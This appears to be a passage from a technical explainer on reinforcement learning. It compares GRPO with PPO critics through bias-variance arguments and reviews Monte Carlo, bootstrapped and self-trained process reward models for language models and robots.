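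Control tasks allowed a fuller comparison because runs take little compute. Wei and colleagues used a simulated pendulum and a running robot, and gave the reward only at the end of each episode. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with heavy bootstrapping at a batch size of 4 for 5-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes, and 65,536 for 200-step episodes. On the robot with 200-step episodes, PPO with moderate or light bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536.

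### Direction and noise

Wei and colleagues explain these results with a version of the bias-variance trade-off. An update moves the policy's parameters in some direction, and the ideal direction is the true *gradient*, along which expected reward rises fastest. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average direction and the true gradient, so $c=1$ means that the average points exactly the right way. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the estimate from a single response, relative to the squared length of the average. With a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

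$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces $\nu/B$ but can't raise the result above $c$. Bootstrapping tends to lower both $\nu$ and $c$.

For example, suppose Dr. GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, and a bootstrapping critic has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.16 for GRPO and 0.27 for the critic. With 100,000 it is 0.98 and 0.90. If $c_G,\nu_G$ belong to GRPO and $c_P,\nu_P$ to PPO, the curves cross at

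$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2}$$

which here is about 11,800 responses. A critic that bootstraps less, with $c=0.99$ and $\nu=2{,}000$, would keep its lead until about 96,500. The calculation resembles the one for design 37 in the web shop.

To check the formula, Wei and colleagues estimated true gradients for the control tasks from about two million episodes each. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ at the largest batch size and used them to predict the cosines at six smaller ones. The predictions were typically off by 0.003 for the robot and 0.015 for the pendulum. On the robot, PPO's average direction was always less accurate than GRPO's, but PPO was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise $\nu$ on the robot grew from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes, which fits the later crossovers in longer tasks.

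They made none of these crossover measurements on language models, whose training also departs from the theory in several ways. For example, some of the data come from slightly older versions of the policy, and the optimizer changes the direction of each step. The results for mathematics and terminal work follow the predicted pattern but don't confirm the mechanism.

In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with light bootstrapping at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline alone therefore accounts for what the lightly bootstrapped critic achieved there. Wei and colleagues didn't include $\lambda=1$ in their language-model runs, and in VC-PPO's experiment a policy $\lambda$ just below 1 did much better than 1. It remains unclear whether a language model's policy gains from bootstrapping once its critic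 is well trained.

### Paying for the critic

A critic takes memory and computation, and a badly trained one can ruin the policy. But it can assess a single response on its own, so the program doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. It can also distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response.

On the terminal tasks, PPO with moderate bootstrapping and 128 responses per update scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 hours of computation on one high-end processor. GRPO took 512 responses per update and 342 hours to score 32.9%. Pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared, took about 50 hours more, but PPO still used less computation with those hours included. At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computation.

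Generating the responses took about 80% of GRPO's computation on these tasks. The estimates also exclude the cost of the machines that ran the agents' commands, which rises roughly with the number of responses. Including this cost would favour methods that learn from smaller batches, as would tasks that need paid tools or longer episodes.

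## What changes when a reward model is trained on its own predictions?

The critics in the last section predicted a reward that came from elsewhere, usually a check of the final answer. Many tasks have no such check, so developers train a *reward model* to supply the score. Errors in a critic that serves only as a baseline make training noisier, but errors in a reward model do more damage because the policy learns to produce whatever the model overrates.

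A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer, so it needs a training label for each step. Expert annotation is slow and expensive, and most automatic methods start from the outcome instead. These methods can either average outcomes or learn from predictions at later steps.

### Counting successful continuations

To label a step by Monte Carlo, a program takes the partial answer up to that step, has a language model finish it $K$ times, and checks the final answers. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the results into a label. If $z_i$ is 1 when continuation $i$ reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, the labels are

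$$\text{soft}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K z_i,\qquad \text{hard}=\max_i z_i$$

The soft label estimates the chance of success from that point. With $K=8$ continuations and a true chance of 50%, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25/8}=0.18$, so two equally promising steps can easily get labels of 0.375 and 0.625. With 32 continuations, the standard deviation falls to 0.09, but generating them takes four times as much compute.

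The noise is smaller when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. At a true chance of 95%, eight continuations give a standard deviation of only 0.08. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, therefore start with six continuations per step and add more, up to 32, only where the estimate is still uncertain. They train the process reward model on the soft label $\hat\mu$ with the loss

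$$-\left[\hat\mu\log f+(1-\hat\mu)\log(1-f)\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's score. The expected loss is lowest when $f$ equals the average label, so the noise in individual labels averages out over similar steps. With this model guiding its search, a 9-billion-parameter language model solved 76.2% of the problems in MATH500, more than with any other process reward model they tried. However, the paper lists MATH500 among the sources of its training problems too, so this result may overstate performance on new ones.

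The hard label instead estimates the chance that at least one of the $K$ continuations succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^K$ if each succeeds with probability $p$. With eight continuations, a step with a 10% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 more than half the time.

### Whose success does the label measure?

Both labels depend on the model that continues the answer. Suppose it reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a certain mistake, because it usually corrects the mistake, but only 5% of the time after a correct step in a harder problem.

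| Step | Average soft label | Hard label is 1, $K=8$ | Hard label is 1, $K=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip that the model often repairs | 0.60 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Correct step in a hard problem | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |

The soft label is far higher for the slip than for the correct step, and drawing more samples only makes that order more certain. It also pushes both hard labels toward 1.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgments of the same steps. Across the seven models they used to write continuations, the labels agreed with the human annotators on only 61–67% of steps. Stronger models didn't reliably do better. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, best balanced missed errors against false alarms, while a general model with 32 billion parameters was among the worst. One possible reason is that more capable models correct more of the earlier mistakes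 in their continuations.

To reduce this problem, they had a second language model read every successful continuation. If a later step explicitly corrected the step under review, they counted the continuation as a failure for that step. They then tested reward models on ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics solutions. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones. On the easiest set of problems, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 33% to 56%.

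One problem in the paper is to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The reward model trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6.

The soft label can still be a good estimate of value. If the same model will finish the answer, the estimate used to guide a search should include that model's chance of repairing a mistake. The label is misleading when someone uses it to judge whether the step itself is correct, or when a different model finishes the answer.

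### Training early scores on later ones

Monte Carlo labels require many extra continuations. A bootstrapped reward model can instead learn to score partial answers using the complete answers already available.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from the usual kind of reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. If $r^w$ is the final score of the preferred response and $r^l$ that of the rejected one, the standard loss is

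$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma(r^w-r^l),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The reward model produces a score after every token, but this loss uses only the last one. The earlier scores are close to noise. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the response with the higher score at its halfway point was the preferred one 51% of the time.

Nikulkov adds two losses. Let $r_k$ be the score after token $k$ and $r_T$ the score at the end. The first loss ties neighbouring scores together:

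$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(r_{k-1}-\text{sg}[r_k]\right)^2$$

The second ties every earlier score to the final one:

$$L_{\text{look}}=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left(r_k-\text{sg}[r_T]\right)^2$$

The symbol sg, for *stop-gradient*, means that training treats the bracketed term as a fixed target. Without it, the first loss would also pull later scores back toward earlier ones, and each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next score instead of equaling the expected next score. The full training loss is $L_{\text{pref}}$ plus 0.1 times the first loss and 0.01 times the second, for both responses.

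The smoothness loss has a TD(0) target with no reward along the way. The lookahead loss has the form of Monte Carlo regression, and Nikulkov describes it that way, but its target is also a prediction. In Monte Carlo regression the target would be the true reward $R$, which nobody observes here. The lookahead loss trains each early score toward

$$\mathbb{E}[r_T\mid \text{text so far}]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{text so far}]+\mathbb{E}[r_T-R\mid \text{text so far}]$$

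The last term is the error inherited from the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates answers with bulleted lists by 2 points. If the opening words of an answer make a list 80% likely, the target for those words is 1.6 points too high. Nikulkov assumes that the final score is right on average, which makes this term zero.

These are the percentages of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher score.

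| Model | Final score, standard | Final score, with both losses | Halfway score, standard | Halfway score, with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

This is good evidence that the early scores are informative, because the preference labels come from outside the model. However, it tests only the order of the scores, and a model that overrated every list would still pass if the people who supplied the labels also favored lists.

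Finding errors is harder. Nikulkov trained a Llama 3.1 8B version on mathematics, using only the correctness of final answers, and it averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in solutions. That was 1.7 points above the best earlier method of the same kind, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5.

The model with both losses can also serve as the critic in PPO, which saves training a separate one. With its weights frozen, it reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, without lowering the scores that a separate reward model gave the policy. But these runs used $\lambda=1$, where the critic is only a baseline, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the early scores.

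Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, also train process reward models by reducing the differences between successive scores. They report improvements of up to 6.6% when the model picks the best of several complete answers, and up to 23.7% in tree search, which uses the scores to decide which partial answers to extend. When they combined the scores with a check of the final answer in reinforcement learning, 2,500 training examples were enough to match what other methods achieved with 50,100. This result supports adding step scores to an observed outcome, which is safer than replacing the outcome with them.

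### A constant score is perfectly consistent

If a reward model gives every text a score of 0.7, whether the text is finished or not, every term in Nikulkov's two added losses is $(0.7-0.7)^2=0$, the lowest possible value. Any other constant score also gives zero loss. A model that gives 1 to every answer that opens confidently and 0 to every other answer has zero loss too, provided that it never changes its score after the opening.

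Only the preference loss rules these solutions out. It equals $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$ per pair when the score is constant, and a model that ranks the pairs correctly can bring it close to zero. The weights on the added losses therefore matter. Nikulkov varied the weight on the lookahead loss for the Llama model, with the smoothness loss switched off.

| Weight | Final accuracy (%) | Halfway accuracy (%) | Mean squared gap between early and final scores |
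|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 53.4 | 11.41 |
| 0.01 | 92.7 | 77.9 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 88.3 | 66.8 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 0.23 |

Training the reward model on its own predictions helps when that loss term has a small weight. With a weight of 1, the scores agree with one another far better than at 0.01, but the final score picks the preferred response much less often. The stop-gradient prevents the term from affecting the final score directly, so the harm probably comes through the network that all the scores share.

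A small gap between early and final scores is not reliable evidence that the early scores are good predictions, although Nikulkov calls it the strongest evidence. In the table, the gap is smallest where accuracy is worst. As with the Bellman error, predictions can agree closely and still be wrong. Nikulkov also used a more demanding check, which tests whether the current score predicts how much the score will change later. The current score couldn't predict this if the scores were correct conditional expectations, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so the early scores are only approximately right.

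Halfway accuracy peaked at 82.1% with the smoothness loss on and the lookahead loss off, and at 80.3% with the lookahead loss alone. So one-step and long-range targets can do about equally well when both are ultimately based on the same final prediction.

### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

A reward model for robots can often learn from an observed outcome, because someone or something can check whether the task is done. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a vision-language model to predict the chance of success from a task description and the last five observations. The target is

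$$y_t=\begin{cases}z & \text{at the last step}\\ \hat p^-(x_t^+) & \text{before that}\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the outcome, $\hat p^-$ is a slowly updated copy of the model, and $x_t^+$ is the model's input with the next observation added. Because the last target is observed, a constant score no longer satisfies the loss unless every run ends the same way. (For failed runs, Wu and colleagues replace the 0 with a higher number if the run resembles successful ones, so part of the observed outcome is itself an estimate.)

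Bootstrapping again has the advantage of lower variance. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 and will be either 0.45 or 0.55 after the next step. A Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. A perfect one-step target equals the true chance after that step, so its variance is 0.0025, a hundredth of that. Wu and colleagues prove that the perfect one-step target has the same mean as the Monte Carlo target and never has a higher variance. Their proof assumes that the predictor uses the whole history, but the actual model sees only five observations, so aliasing can bias its targets.

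They trained the model with each kind of target on runs from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The results are averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Measure | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the forward order of a demonstration (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Scores fall when the demonstration runs backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
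| Successful runs rank above failed ones (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

TD's large advantage is in the first two rows, which measure only temporal order. Suppose the policy has a 90% chance of success throughout a five-step task. Accurate scores would be 0.9 at every step, with no order. A half-trained TD model that began at 0.5 might score the steps 0.5, 0.55, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9, because information about the outcome reaches the late steps first. It would get a perfect order score even though its values were too low at four of the five steps. This delay can't fully explain TD's lead, though, because updating the slow copy less often generally lowered both order scores on the one group of tasks where Wu and colleagues tried it.

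The third row does measure accuracy, but only for the last prediction of each run, where Monte Carlo was slightly more accurate. Both methods train that prediction directly on the outcome. Their targets differ at the intermediate steps, which the comparison leaves out. A fair test would stop runs halfway, let the policy continue many times from each stopping point, and compare the success rate from each point with the prediction made there.

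The Monte Carlo model may still have been worse at intermediate steps. It had 1,600 training runs, and every frame of a run had the same label, so a large network could learn to recognize the run and repeat its outcome. In one failed run that Wu and colleagues show, the robot never gets a proper grip, yet the Monte Carlo scores are fairly high while the TD scores stay low. But a few examples can't establish which model was more accurate overall.

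Using the TD model as a reward raised a policy's success rate on LIBERO's longest tasks by 10.8 percentage points over 6,400 training episodes, while training on the outcome alone lowered it by 1.4 points. The comparison with Monte Carlo targets did not include policy training, so this gain doesn't show that a bootstrapped reward model trains policies better than a Monte Carlo one.

### Rewarding progress or rewarding a good position

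A model that predicts success can be used to reward a step by the chance of success after the step (the Q-function) or by how much the step changed that chance (the advantage). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward, while using the Q-function as the reward can lead to a worse policy.

Let $\mu$ be the policy that finishes the partial answers and $\pi$ the policy in training, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total reward. The proof uses the *performance difference lemma*:

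$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Here $A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$ and $H$ is the number of steps. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest true reward.

When a language model receives a reward only at the end, the intermediate chances of success cancel out of this sum, as the predictions did in the drive-home example. With Q-functions, nothing cancels, so the sum counts a promising position again at every step.

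For example, suppose a problem takes two steps, and $\mu$ starts with algebra half the time and trial and error the other half. After algebra, $\mu$ succeeds 30% of the time, although the best second step always succeeds. After trial and error, every second step succeeds 80% of the time. The table assumes the best second step in each case.

| First step | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
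|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1.0 | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 | −0.25 + 0.70 = 0.45 |
| Trial and error | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The Q-values favour trial and error because $\mu$ is bad at algebra. The advantages favour algebra, and by exactly the right margin of 0.2.

Wu and colleagues set the reward at each step to the predicted chance of success from the current position, minus 1. Suppose a quick method takes five steps and succeeds 70% of the time, and a careful one takes 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. If the predictions are accurate and runs have the same length whether or not they succeed, the average total reward is 5 × (−0.3) = −1.5 for the quick method and 20 × (−0.1) = −2 for the careful one. Training on this reward would therefore favor the less reliable method. In practice, failed attempts often continue until time runs out and receive a larger penalty, which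 works against this bias. The policies did improve on all four groups of tasks.

The theorem doesn't require $\mu$ to be a good policy, but a bad one gives little guidance. If $\mu$ fails from every unfinished answer, every step before the last has an advantage of zero, and the step reward only repeats the outcome.

The estimates also have to be accurate. If a learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the training data, the resulting policy can fall short of the best one by as much as

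$$2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

plus any shortfall from imperfect optimization. $C$ measures how much more often some policy could visit a step than the training data does. With ten steps, $C=4$ and a typical error of 0.01, the limit is 0.4, on a scale where the best possible total is 1. Monte Carlo labels are much noisier than that. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the difference between two soft labels with $K=8$ has a standard deviation of 0.25. Reducing that to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations from each point.

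If each step's reward is the difference between successive scores, errors in the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up over a complete answer, and only errors in the first and last scores remain. If the last score is the observed outcome, intermediate errors cannot change which complete answer to a prompt earns the highest total reward.

Jia and colleagues also ask how much step labels add to outcomes alone. They show that a learner can fit step rewards by regression on total rewards, and that the extra data this requires grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions. When a language model's state is the whole text so far, the last state is the entire answer, so covering all the states means covering all the complete answers, which may take exponentially more data. The result is more encouraging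 for robots, where different histories can lead to the same state.

### Self-training with and without outcomes

Wu and colleagues' model uses *anchored* bootstrapping, in which a model learns from its own predictions but every run ends in an outcome that can correct them. In *unanchored* self-training, a model's judgments produce its next training labels without new outside evidence. Self-rewarding language models can work this way, by writing several answers, scoring the answers themselves and training on those scores.

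Suppose a reward model scores a wrong answer at three successive points as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and training moves each score toward the next. If the final score has no target, all three settle at 0.9 and the loss falls to zero. If the final score is instead trained toward the observed outcome of 0, all three settle at 0.

Errors can also accumulate from round to round. Suppose each round of training adds an error of $e$ in favour of long answers, and a share $\beta$ of the labels comes from observed outcomes while the rest comes from the previous round's scores. The error after round $n+1$ is

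$$E_{n+1}=(1-\beta)E_n+e$$

With $e=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the accumulated error levels off at $e/\beta=0.1$. With no observed outcomes, it grows by 0.01 every round and reaches 0.5 after 50 rounds. Real errors may not all point in the same direction, and the studies in this section don't measure them over many rounds without new outcomes, so the calculation shows that errors can accumulate but not how much they usually do.

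Self-training can also help. After their first correction, Xie and colleagues trained a reward model on the remaining labels and let it revise them. Wherever its score differed from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaced the label. They repeated this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 44.3 to 57.4. (The accuracies printed beside those scores imply about 47 for the starting point, so the true gain may be nearer 11 points than 13.)

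A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose ten steps look alike to the model, with eight labeled 1 and two labeled 0. The model first scores all ten at 0.8. At a threshold of 0.3, the two 0 labels become 0.8 and the others stay at 1, which raises the average label to 0.96. The second round changes nothing. The third raises the two 0.8 labels to 0.96 and the average to 0.992, so the majority label becomes nearly certain. This removes two false alarms if the ten steps are correct, but it removes the only two correct labels if every step contains a mistake that the continuing model usually repairs.

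Xie and colleagues justify the revision by saying that few labels were still wrong at that stage. But when they compared corrected labels from the same pair of models with human annotations, only 69% matched. The reward model still improved on ProcessBench, where humans marked the errors, so the revisions helped more than they hurt. The improvement was less valuable for choosing answers. When the final reward model picked one of eight answers written by a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 75.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer without a reward model.

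The most direct way to correct a reward model as the policy changes is to train it on new outcomes. Wu and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a real robot arm. In one version, the reward model and the policy trained on 50 runs, the improved policy produced 50 more, and both trained again. In the other, the reward model trained once on all 100 runs and stayed fixed during policy training. The version with updates succeeded in 85 of 100 final attempts, compared with 75 for the version with the fixed reward model and 62 for the original policy. The ten-attempt difference between the two versions is about 1.8 standard errors.
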